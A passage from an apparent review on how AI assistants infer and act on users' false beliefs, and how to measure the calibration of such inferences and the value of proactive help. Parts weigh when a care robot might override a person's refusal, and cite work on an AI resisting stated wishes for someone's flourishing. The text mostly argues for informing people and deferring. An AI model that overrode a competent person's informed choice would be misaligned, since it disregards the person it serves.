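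Modelling what the raters believed can help. In four test cases with a simulated rater, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs, the ratings could not show which the rater preferred.

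Here, a user's false belief is a reason to reinterpret her rating, and preferably to show her more, but not to ignore what she wants. The method could also go wrong in the same way as q, because a system that assumed too readily that raters had missed something could dismiss a bad rating it deserved.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that it can be right to stop someone who has the facts wrong. In his example, a man is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says anyone may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". The man's goal is clear, and only his belief about the bridge is wrong.

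Mill permits intervention only in narrow circumstances. If the bridge is merely risky, he thinks the man should get a warning and then decide for himself, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A robot that gives forgetfulness a probability of 0.87 is like someone who knows only that the bridge is risky. It also hasn't established that its record is right, whereas in Mill's example somebody has checked the bridge.

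The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed a similar idea, now known as soft paternalism, in *Harm to Self* (1986). He argued that others may stop someone from harming themselves if the choice isn't voluntary, or delay them long enough to find out whether it is. Ignorance of an important fact can make a choice less than voluntary. Feinberg rejects hard paternalism, which is interference with a competent adult's voluntary choice.

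Both views allow an assistant to stop someone long enough to tell them something they don't know, but not to keep overriding them once they know it. Both also fit reversible interventions better than irreversible ones. The man Mill turns back can walk onto the bridge a minute later if he still wants to, but a woman who has swallowed a tablet hidden in her porridge can no longer refuse it.

Even a short delay is a burden. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) points out that compulsory waiting periods also hold up people who have already thought carefully, so these periods don't fully count as soft paternalism under Feinberg's test. The woman who explained on Monday that Dr Patel had stopped the drug would reasonably object to explaining it again on Tuesday.

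*Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI might, for the sake of a person's long-term flourishing, resist what they say they want, but it leaves the question open. Mill's bridge doesn't help justify that kind of resistance. If the woman knows what the tablet does and would still rather have a clear head, she isn't missing a fact that the robot could supply; they disagree about what is good for her.

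### Telling people first, and a floor under deference

An assistant that suspects a false belief can usually tell the person what it knows and then let them decide. Suppose the time and annoyance this takes reduce the value of the outcome by 1 unit, and the chance of a wrong choice afterward is q′. With the earlier stakes, telling the woman and then waiting is worth 6 − 11.5q′, which is better than acting if q′ is below 0.30. So even if she would choose wrongly half the time without the information, informing her is better than overriding her as long as it brings her error rate below 30%.

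Telling people something true doesn't always change what they believe. When the robot Pepper correctly told people about the moved balls, they had no way to check, and 84% rejected what it said. Showing the woman the tablet still in its compartment would probably work better than telling her it is there.

If she has seen the evidence and still refuses, a designer could require the robot to accept her decision. In their later paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose such an absolute rule for shutdown, under which an instruction to shut down takes priority over the task, however valuable. The estimate of q then can't affect whether the robot complies, so overestimating q does no harm in this case. They admit that absolute priorities work badly for vaguer rules. A robot that took "do not kill" literally could never drive, since every journey carries a small risk of killing someone. Shutdown is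 easier because people can prepare for it, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot goes off.

A fixed minimum level of deference leads to a worse result when the person is wrong. If q is 0.9, accepting her decision is worth −3.35, while overriding it would be worth 2.5. A care home that programs its robots to accept refusals should therefore have a nurse look into each refusal, preferably before the next dose is due.

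Whether the floor is worth keeping depends on how well the robot identifies people who are likely to choose wrongly. Suppose it flags people it thinks have a 50% chance of doing so. Overriding a flagged person's choice gains 1.25 if the chance really is 50%, but loses 3.35 if it is 10%. Ignoring the floor would therefore be better on average only if more than 73% of the flags were right. Even then, the robot should first accept a refusal and call the nurse, unless she would arrive too late.

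## Measuring whether belief attributions are calibrated

Overriding people is worthwhile only if enough of the robot's flags are right, and the thresholds for asking and advising also rely on its probabilities being accurate. Those probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability are true. To check this, a tester gets a probability for a specific claim about one person's belief, finds out what that person believed, and scores the probability against the answer. Finding out what the person believed is the hardest step, because nobody can observe a belief directly.

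### Getting a probability

The claim has to be definite enough to be right or wrong. "She is forgetful" is too vague, but "At 8.05 on Tuesday she believes she has taken that morning's tablet" is specific enough. The claim also has to be about her belief rather than whether she took the tablet, since she may know that she hasn't taken it. The assistant should record the probability it assigns to the claim before it acts, including on mornings when it decides to stay silent. If it divides its probability among several explanations, one of them should be "none of these", like KnowNo's "not listed" option.

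A language model can state its confidence as a number. *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives an example prompt in which a model reads part of a negotiation and rates from 1 to 10 how likely it is that both speakers will end up satisfied. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for a percentage along with the answer to a four-choice question. It counts a refusal as a random answer given with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the difficult questions. For a yes-or-no claim about a belief, the equivalent confidence is 50%.

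Testers can also read off the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer before it writes one. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with asking for stated confidence in 54 open-weight models that answered two-choice questions in French. The models were right less often than people (66% against 72%) but more confident (86% against 79%). The study also measured how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Stated confidence scored 57% for models and 71% for people. The models' answer probabilities also scored 71%, across the 48 models for which the researchers could compute them. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' mistakes that their stated confidence mostly left out. The gap between the two measures was smaller in the nine largest models. The study did not test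 closed models.

These figures concern models' confidence in their own quiz answers, and confidence about a user may behave differently. Calibration varies even between quizzes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average and that confidence rose with accuracy, but they were overconfident on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and underconfident on at least one other. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is closer to the problem because it had six leading models guess an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was not a useful indicator of whether the guess was right. MirageBench's self-reports were no better for choosing between models. Age is not a belief, but it is also a fact about a person that the model has to infer. A developer who plans to use stated confidence in a threshold should test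 it on the kind of claim the threshold is for.

### Finding out what the person believed

Testers can write scenarios in which what a person saw determines what they believe, as in the story of Sally and the marble. These scenarios are easy to write, and the right answer is never in dispute. But, like Kolb and colleagues' simulated house, they assume that people notice everything in view, remember all of it, and work out nothing for themselves. Good calibration on them therefore shows only that an assistant can keep track of what people had the chance to see.

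Asking the person is more direct, provided the tester asks before anyone reveals the facts or the assistant's guess. But asking can change the belief. A woman who was sure she had taken her tablet may go and check once someone brings it up, and may check more carefully every morning after that. The tester can draw less attention to the tablet by asking "What have you had this morning?" rather than "Have you taken your tablet?" The tester can also ask on a random sample of mornings and see whether she behaves differently on those days.

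People don't always report what they think. In *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024) suggest that negotiators hide their aims to get a better deal and that strangers may be saying things only to be polite. People also seem to use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5.

Belief attributions can also be tested against a person's later behaviour. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) had a model predict whether chemistry students would get their next step right, then checked the students' actual answers. But behaviour is as ambiguous here as in inverse planning, because a student who understands the chemistry may still make an arithmetic mistake.

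Mistakes in the tester's record of what a person believes make a well-calibrated assistant look poorly calibrated. Suppose an assistant assigns 95% probability to each of a set of claims and 95% of them are true, but the tester records the wrong answer one time in ten. The claims will then appear to be right 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1), so the assistant will look overconfident. If the tester uses two methods to determine the answers for some of the same episodes, the rate at which the methods disagree gives an idea of how large this effect is.

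### Scoring the forecasts

Let p be the probability for each claim, and let y be 1 if the person held the belief and 0 if not. Over N claims:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of a claim is q, the expected score for stating a probability of p is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest when p equals q. An assistant therefore cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging.

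Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. The tester sorts the claims into bins by their stated probability, such as 60–70%, and compares each bin's average forecast with the share of its claims that were true:

expected calibration error = Σ (claims in bin / N) × |average forecast in bin − share true in bin|

Suppose a woman closes her pill box without taking a tablet on 100 occasions, and she really forgot on 49 of them. The robot that leaves out the changed prescription puts the probability of forgetting at 0.87 every time. Its Brier score is 0.49 × (0.87 − 1)² + 0.51 × (0.87 − 0)², or about 0.39, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 0.5. The robot with the full model reports 0.49 every time and scores about 0.25.

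The robot that always assigns a probability of 0.49 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell one woman from another, so it would ask all 100 of them. A third robot takes into account whether a letter from the doctor has arrived recently. It assigns 0.80 to the 50 women without a letter, of whom 40 have forgotten, and 0.18 to the other 50, of whom 9 have. A fourth robot uses the same information about letters but is overconfident about forgetting.

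| What the robot says | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 every time | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 or 0.18, depending on the letter | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 0.98 or 0.60, depending on the letter | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.81 |

The last column, AUROC, measures discrimination, the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Hou and colleagues used it for quiz answers. AUROC depends only on how the probabilities are ranked, so the third and fourth robots get the same value even though only the third could safely leave alone the women with letters.

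*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses a formula by Murphy that shows how the Brier score combines the two qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Here, calibration error is the average squared gap between forecast and frequency. Resolution is how far the frequencies in the bins spread around the overall rate, and base-rate uncertainty depends only on how common the belief is. The third robot's Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.096 + 0.250 = 0.154, and the score for the robot that always says 0.87 is 0.144 − 0 + 0.250 = 0.394. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a simpler summary, the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always stating the overall rate. The third robot improves on that baseline by 38%, while the fourth does slightly worse than the baseline despite having better information.

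An assistant that watches someone for a while should also revise its estimates of what they believe by the right amount. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests this for scientific claims by comparing each change in a model's odds with the change in how often the claims turned out to be true. The same test would work for beliefs attributed to a person. When the woman shut the pill box, the robot's odds of a changed prescription over forgetfulness rose by a factor of 2.25. If the real odds rise by a factor of only 1.5 over many such episodes, the robot is giving the closed lid too much weight.

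A hundred episodes are enough to show that the robot's estimate of 0.87 is miscalibrated, but not to detect small errors. With 49 cases of forgetting in 100, the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower, and narrowing that margin to three points takes about 1,070 episodes. The episodes also need to come from many people, because a hundred mornings with one woman whose doctor has stopped the drug amount to a single case.

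### True beliefs, false beliefs and different users

Most of what people believe about their surroundings is true, so an assistant can score well overall without detecting any of the false beliefs. If 5% of beliefs are false, an assistant that gives every belief the same 5% chance of being false is calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.05.

*Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a separate record of what each person saw, heard and did. The system can count an event towards a claim about someone's belief only if the person had access to the event, it comes from a suitable kind of source, and it bears on the claim. When Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the cabinet, the system records that Kevin heard this, not that the magazine is there. If Kevin never opened a cupboard, the system treats its contents as unknown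 to him and does not record the cupboard as empty.

To test this, Liao and colleagues took 50 stories in which someone sees an object in one place before it moves to another. They varied where the object went and whether the person saw it move, then asked the system where the object was and where the person thought it was. Without the separate records, the system answered 61% of the belief questions correctly overall, with 100% accuracy when the person had seen the move and 22% when they hadn't. All 78 of its wrong answers about unseen moves gave the object's real location, as if the person had the same information as the system. With the records, accuracy on unseen moves rose to 99%. Every version of the system gave the object's real location correctly when asked for it, so a test of factual knowledge would not have revealed the errors about beliefs.

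The method handles the curse of knowledge well, but it would not help the robot with the pill box, because the robot's own record is out of date. It also needs a reliable account of who saw what, which is available in the stories but not in a kitchen. Although the paper describes calibrating evidence, Liao and colleagues say that their final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities. They measured accuracy, and even when a system is right 99% of the time, its scores can be a very poor guide to which answers are wrong.

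CogBattery's stories show a smaller gap of the same kind. The models answered 89% of questions about true beliefs correctly and 77% of those about false beliefs, while people scored 98–99% on both.

To check calibration separately for true and false beliefs, a tester should group episodes by something the robot knew when it made the forecast, such as whether the belief it attributed to the person was true or false according to its own records. Grouping by whether the person was actually mistaken gives misleading results. Suppose a robot gives a 30% chance of a false belief in each of 100 episodes, and 30 of the people are in fact mistaken. The robot is perfectly calibrated, but a tester who looks only at those 30 people will find an average forecast of 30% for something that was true every time, and wrongly conclude that the robot's forecasts are far too low. Accuracy, however, can be compared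 between people who were mistaken and people who weren't.

Calibration also needs to be scored separately for each user. In a care home where half the residents have memory problems, closing the pill box might mean forgetting in 80% of their episodes and in 20% of everyone else's. A robot that assigns a 50% probability every time is calibrated overall but miscalibrated for every resident. The amount of data on each user also matters. In the recommender studied in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024), confidence tended to be higher for users with longer histories, but some users with very short histories also got confident recommendations. For instance, someone who has watched only three Avengers films gets the fourth. That guess about interests is probably safe. A robot that has seen a new resident close her pill box three times has much weaker evidence,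 and scoring new users separately would show whether its confidence reflects that.

### Confidence at the moment of acting

An assistant acts when it assigns a high probability to a claim about what someone believes, and some of those probabilities are high only by mistake. The forecasts it acts on can therefore be much worse than its forecasts overall, and they are the ones that affect people.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, found an extreme case of miscalibration in a variant of chess. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. On every turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was, and the software logged the true answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures of pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. It was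 right in none of the 22 cases in a first batch of games and one of the 40 in a second. Over all its captures, its Brier score was 0.14, worse than the 0.02 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's remaining pieces.

Finding the royal piece may have been impossible. None of the predictors Joshi tried, including one built by hand with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat the even spread against this opponent. The model's error was to favor some pieces over others instead of giving each the same probability. Captures are also an unusual sample, because a piece that is easy to take is less likely to be the royal one, so Joshi also scored the forecasts on every turn except the opening moves, when the answer can be deduced from the rules. The forecasts were still worse than the even spread, but by a smaller margin.

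Four other set-ups, using models from Google and OpenAI, were right in 14% to 50% of their confident captures. Each figure is based on only 8 to 24 captures, and only the best and worst of the five set-ups differ clearly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, so the result may reflect its general overconfidence. Joshi argues against this on the grounds that the confident captures account for about 99% of the gap between the model and the even spread. But the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes would dominate the gap for any overconfident model.

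A tester can learn little about calibration from who wins a game. In one game, the model put 90% of its probability for the royal piece's location on two squares and none on a third. It took the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the royal one. A care robot could also succeed by luck, if it reminded a woman for the wrong reason on a morning when she happened to need the reminder. The game is a limited guide to such robots because its opponent was a simple program and the model was guessing the location of a piece, not what a user believed.

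Perfect calibration at each step of a long task doesn't determine how often every step is right. An agent planning someone's week might make ten inferences about what they know, each with a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all ten are right 60% of the time. If they all come from one stale record, the figure can be as high as 95%, and if no two errors ever occur in the same plan, it is 50%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and proposes computing the calibration error separately at checkpoints during a task. In its experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the task.

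### When the assistant never learns the answer

The robot finds out what the woman believed only if it asks or reminds her. On mornings when it stays silent, perhaps nobody ever finds out. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded answer for a case. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) mentions child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes only for the families they decide to investigate.

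Suppose the robot speaks up in 600 of 1,000 episodes, giving an average probability of 70% that the woman has forgotten, and 420 of these women have. Judged by these episodes alone, it looks perfectly calibrated. In the other 400 episodes, it gives a probability of 10% and stays silent. About 40 of these women should then have forgotten, but 100 have, and the robot's records contain none of these misses.

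The robot's reminders also make calibration harder to measure, because once it has reminded the woman, nobody can see whether she would have remembered on her own. *Ground(less) Truth* treats this problem separately from missing labels because the assistant's action changes the outcome itself. The problem matters most when testers judge her belief from her later behaviour, and they can avoid it by establishing her belief before the robot speaks.

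The simplest correction is for the robot to ask on a random sample of the mornings when it would have stayed silent. If it asks in one in ten of the 400 silent episodes, about 10 of those 40 women will have forgotten. Each represents ten episodes, so the estimate for all 400 is 100. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two general conditions for such corrections to work. Whether a case has a label must depend only on information that the tester also has, and every kind of case must have some chance of getting a label. A robot that never asks below a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, and reweighting cannot correct for that. A nurse who chooses whom to question by their facial expressions breaks the first, unless someone records the expressions. Without these conditions, the data may give only a range of possible answers.

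If random questions are too intrusive, a care home might use the fact that some nurses already ask about tablets more readily than others. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on similar differences, in cases that reach different decision-makers more or less by chance, as when one judge grants bail and another would have refused it. The care home could also use expert judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment can prevent doctors from learning whether they would have recovered. It scores a model normally where the outcome is known and against experts' guesses where it isn't. A daughter who knows her mother's habits could supply such guesses about the silent mornings, but the tester should report them separately, since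 she may share the robot's mistakes.

### Knowing that someone is unsure

So far we have assumed that a person either holds a belief or doesn't. Suppose the robot puts a 50% probability on the woman believing she has taken her tablet. It may be unable to tell whether she is sure that she has or sure that she hasn't, in which case it should ask her. Or she may have said, "I might have had it, I can't remember." The robot then knows her state of mind quite well, and it would help to show her the pill box rather than ask, because she doesn't know the answer. A single probability for a yes-or-no belief is the same in both situations.

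To separate them, the assistant has to estimate the person's own probability. Sicilia and Alikhani test whether language models can do this. They call the person's probability P and the real probability p, and define false uncertainty as P − p. A false belief is the extreme case of false uncertainty. If the woman is 90% sure she has taken her tablet, and people in her situation have taken it half the time, her false uncertainty is 0.4.

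Sicilia and Alikhani used three collections of real conversations. In the first, pairs of people negotiated over camping supplies and then rated their satisfaction. In the second, strangers talked by video and then privately rated how much they liked each other and how much they thought the other liked them. In the third, people booked hotels and restaurants, and other people later rated how satisfied the customer seemed. Sicilia and Alikhani converted the ratings into probabilities and had seven language models estimate those probabilities from the transcripts.

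The models' raw estimates were off by an average of 45 percentage points, far worse than giving everyone the average rating. Fitting a straight line to 100 examples, which corrects for a model that always guesses too high or too extreme, cut the error to 22 points. The corrected estimates explained only about 1.5% of the variation between people on average, and 7.5% at best. Among the strangers, people's own guesses about how much their partner liked them did little better, explaining 2.7%, and these also needed the straight-line correction. No model's direct estimates could predict false uncertainty, and the best specially trained version explained 0.3% of the variation.

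Most of these ratings concern feelings, and the models date from 2024. One task involves a belief in the strict sense, how sure someone was that the other person liked them, and no model explained more than 1.8% of the variation in it. An assistant that reads a transcript and says a user is "about 60% sure" of something is probably guessing, as a person would be.

### Evidence from real users

There is almost no direct evidence on whether the probabilities assistants assign to real users' beliefs are calibrated. Apart from the conversation study, the closest work is about what people know how to do, or about facts and habits.

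Borchers and colleagues used records of ten students who thought aloud while solving chemistry problems, 630 steps in all. Thinking aloud avoids the distortions of recalling thoughts afterwards. GPT-4.1 was given what a student had just said and estimated the chance that their next step would be right. Its estimates averaged 69%, but the students were right only about 36% of the time. When the model was also given the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback, its average estimate rose to 83%. The estimates barely distinguished the steps students would get right from those they would get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.53 for the short context and 0.57 for the long one. A tutor that relied on these estimates would withdraw its help too early. The study is small, the model is old, and a correct step is a sign of knowledge, not a belief.

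Teachers would most like to detect misconceptions, which are false beliefs. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (2026) cites research in which language models inferred students' misconceptions better than simple methods, but worse than methods that model misconceptions explicitly. That ranking doesn't show whether students hold a misconception in 70% of the cases where a language model assigns it a 70% probability.

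*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) contains the most direct test of an assistant's probabilities about its own users. It describes a system that reads a person's emails or watches their screen, writes statements about the person, and gives each statement a confidence from 1 to 10. In the first study, 18 people each supplied 200 emails and judged ten of the full system's statements. They marked 76% as correct, and the Brier score was 0.17. In the second, five people ran the system on their computers for five days and marked 79% of the statements they judged as correct, with a Brier score of 0.28.

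The paper calls the system calibrated in both studies, but the base rates suggest otherwise. Assigning 76% confidence to every statement in the first study would have scored about 0.18, so the system's varying confidence added almost nothing. In the second, assigning 79% every time would have scored about 0.17, and even 50% would have scored 0.25. With five participants, the difference between the system's score and 0.25 could be chance. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much for an assistant that might act on its guesses. But one participant's profile included, with fairly high confidence, an interest that came from a phishing email.

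In the first study, a version of the system that could not look up its earlier statements was right about as often (73%), but its Brier score was 0.36. Measuring only accuracy would have made the two versions look equally good.

Most of the statements were about facts, habits and feelings, such as where someone works or whether they are unhappy in their job. A few were close to being about beliefs, such as the statement that a participant was aware of the risks of investing. Reading a statement before judging it may also have persuaded some participants that it was true. One participant who read that they might be stressed by unread emails said they "felt so validated". This check fails for false beliefs, because someone who reads "You wrongly think the deadline is Friday" will either reject the statement or realise it is right and stop holding the belief.

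## Testing whether the help was wanted and did good

An evaluator has to test an assistant's help as well as its belief attributions, because either can be good when the other is bad. An assistant with perfectly calibrated attributions may correctly infer that the woman with the pill box thinks she has taken her tablet, yet fail to predict that she will therefore leave home without it. Or it may predict this but remind her only when she is already on the bus. Conversely, a slower spacecraft in Lunar Lander is easier to land even if the player doesn't hold the false belief that Reddy and colleagues' algorithm inferred.

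### From recognising a belief to using it

Models often recognise what a person doesn't know but don't take it into account. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the supermarket cashier. The models had to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

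GPT-5 answered 98.5% of the questions about awareness correctly, but only 64.4% of those about behaviour and 40.0% of those about reasonableness. Guessing would score 50% on each. The below-chance score on reasonableness suggests that the model consistently judged Mary by facts she didn't have. Reasoning step by step didn't reliably prevent this mistake. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox in which she has hidden a venomous snake. GPT-4o reasoned that the snake was dangerous and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour knew the snake was there.

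Reminding a model of its own answer about awareness helped more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour questions and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness questions. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached only 42.2% on reasonableness.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) defines the gap as accuracy at recognising mental states minus accuracy at using them. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B recognised 99.4% of mental states but correctly predicted only 28.9% of behaviours. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing and obscures both results. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing it an answered question from a similar story raised its behaviour score to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

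The gap depends on the test. On another benchmark, OpenToM, it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points. Gu and colleagues got 88.1% and 38.5% from the same Llama model on the same stories, so how testers obtain the answers probably matters too. Saxena and colleagues tested only small models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) included newer and larger models and had them write complete plans. In the calendar tasks, five people share their calendars and must fit five meetings into sixteen slots. Two of them then learn that a commitment they had thought movable can't be moved, and they tell either everyone or a single colleague. The model reads the whole story. For each person, it must fill in what that person believes about all five calendars and, separately, write the plan that would disrupt the calendars least given what that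 person knows.

Claude Opus 5.5 got all 455 sets of beliefs right but produced the best plan in only 309 cases (67.9%). Qwen3.5-9B got only 66 sets completely right but still produced 227 best plans, since a plan may depend on only a few calendar entries. When Yin and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs for a subset of 335 plans, Claude's number of best plans rose from 232 to at most 283, so the remaining errors were in planning.

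The gap was wider in the household tasks, in which a model coordinates people who are looking for objects. With the correct beliefs supplied, Qwen3.5-9B chose the right place to send someone in 216 of 218 questions. When it had to run whole tasks with the same beliefs supplied, it finished one of 40 tasks, and in 35 of them it never gave anyone a job. Each task ran only once, so small differences between models mean little.

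### Noticing the misunderstanding that blocks a task

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Words*, tested whether models notice the false belief behind a user's problem. Their benchmark, SynchToM, has 390 cases about software, teaching, cultural differences and personal preferences. Each case includes a log of ten things the user tried, and the model has to explain the misunderstanding, describe the user and solve the problem. In one case, a Western cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were a stock cube. InternLM, a small open model, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. GPT-5 explained that the paste is for dipping and that the broth needs a different base.

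Seeing more of the log improved solutions much more than explanations. On the software cases, GPT-5's score for explaining the misunderstanding went from 68% without the log to 70% with all ten steps, while its score for solving the problem went from 40% to 69%.

The researchers also gave some models a ready-made description of the user's belief and background. On the cultural cases, when Gemini 3 Pro had no log, the correct description raised its solution score from 60% to 78%, and a description taken from a different case lowered it to 50%. Irrelevant text in the prompt may account for some of that drop. With the full log, the wrong description lowered the score by just over one point. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in this test, sometimes scored lower with the correct description than without one.

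SynchToM can't measure how often an assistant wrongly treats a user as mistaken, because the prompt that generated its cases always specified a user who was firmly convinced of something untrue. An assistant that assumed every user was mistaken would not be penalized. A second language model did the scoring, and its scores for solutions exactly matched GPT-5.2's only half the time.

### Matched pairs and the option of silence

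To measure false alarms, an evaluator needs scenarios in which the person is right. One way to get them is to write scenarios in pairs, where the person does the same thing in both but is mistaken in one and informed in the other. For example, the woman with the pill box leaves the lid closed in both scenarios, but in one she wrongly thinks she has had her tablet, and in the other she knows that her doctor has stopped it. An assistant that always reads a closed lid as forgetfulness gets half of these scenarios right, but it scores zero if the evaluator gives credit only when both scenarios in a pair are right.

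The assistant must also be able to discover the difference, perhaps from a letter on the kitchen table or by phoning the pharmacy. Otherwise no assistant could tell the two mornings apart, and the right response to both is probably to ask the person. Some pairs of that kind are worth including to see whether the assistant asks.

Without such contrasts, a test may not measure whether a model uses people's beliefs at all. In the calendar tasks, the best plan in the real world was also the best plan from the person's point of view in 466 of 485 cases, so a planner that ignored what people believed could score 96%. On the 19 cases where the plans differed, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each got ten right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19. The belief questions had the same weakness. When only some people had heard about the changes, copying the real calendars filled in 98.5% of the entries correctly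 but got every outdated belief wrong.

In some scenarios, the person should hold a false belief that does no harm, as *MindHelper* does with David and the apple. For example, the woman might wrongly remember taking today's tablet from the box when she took it from an old packet. Correcting her would be accurate but would not help her.

Every scenario also needs a run in which the assistant does nothing, because the person might have noticed the mistake anyway. To score silence, Xuan and colleagues divide recordings of people's behaviour into moments when an assistant could speak or stay silent. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a system for shops that forecasts the result of each of five interventions, including "Hold", and then chooses one. In one control, the researchers remove only the forecast for "Hold" to test whether predicting the effect of silence improves the choice.

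### Counting the harm

A false-alarm rate can mean either the share of interventions that were unneeded or the share of moments needing no help at which the assistant intervened. Suppose someone needs help at 50 of 1,000 moments, and the assistant steps in at 45 of those and at 50 others. Its false-alarm rate is 53% by the first definition and 5% by the second. An evaluator should report both figures, along with the share of needed interventions that the assistant missed (10% here).

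The evaluator should likewise separate refusals of needless reminders, which show that the person can protect themselves, from refusals of needed ones, which show that the assistant failed to persuade. When accepted help turns out to be wrong, the evaluator should measure how long the person takes to notice and how many steps it takes to undo its effects.

These counts still give equal weight to all mistakes of one kind. Suppose two robots each spend 100 mornings with women who close their pill boxes, and a reminder is needed on 20 of those mornings. A needed reminder scores 10 and an annoying one scores -3. A reminder that leads someone to swallow a withdrawn drug scores -63, as in the earlier example.

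| Robot | Needed reminders given | Needless reminders | Accuracy | Value compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts its medication record | 18 of 20 | 4, all for a withdrawn drug that she swallows | 94% | −72 |
| Checks with the pharmacy first | 14 of 20 | 10, all merely annoying | 84% | +110 |
| Never speaks | 0 of 20 | 0 | 80% | 0 |

The robot that relies on its record makes fewer mistakes of both kinds and does more harm than a robot that never speaks. This ranking depends on the invented harm scores. The two robots that speak would be equally good if a reminder for a withdrawn drug had a harm score of 17.5. An evaluator should therefore set the scores before the test, with people who know the work, and then report how much the scores would have to change to reverse the result.

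### Human verdicts on help and on silence

Pei, Wang and colleagues (*HALO*, 2026) collected human judgements of an agent's silence as well as its help. They used a language model to invent 50 people, each with emails, a calendar, chats, payments and files, and to write 400 scenarios, which human reviewers then checked. Each scenario has four to six events in sequence. At a checkpoint after any of these events, the agent can look things up and then either act or do nothing. Its actions range from pointing something out to the person, to preparing a draft, to sending a message or making a payment.

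Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. They marked each response as acceptable or not, and recorded whether a rejected intervention came too early or too late and whether it did too little or too much. Rejected silences counted as inaction. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9% of its responses acceptable, and GPT-OSS-20B did worst, with 30.4%. Of the 3,575 rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or did too much. Annotators never rejected a silence from Qwen3.8-27B, but only because it almost never stayed silent, and they accepted just 55% of its responses.

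Pei and colleagues then compared pairs of models at shared checkpoints, where the same annotator had judged both models. The table shows how the second model in each pair differed from the first, in percentage points.

| Change | Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro (623 checkpoints) | Qwen3.5-9B to Qwen3.8-27B (201 checkpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | +28.89 | +27.36 |
| Acceptable responses | −14.77 | +14.43 |
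| Interventions that were too early or went too far | +21.51 | +5.97 |

In the Gemini pair, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than Flash because it had fewer acceptable silences, which took away 20.71 points, while its additional acceptable interventions added only 5.94. For every 100 checkpoints, it intervened about 29 more times than Flash but made only about 6 more acceptable interventions. An evaluator who counted only accepted help would have ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro above Flash.

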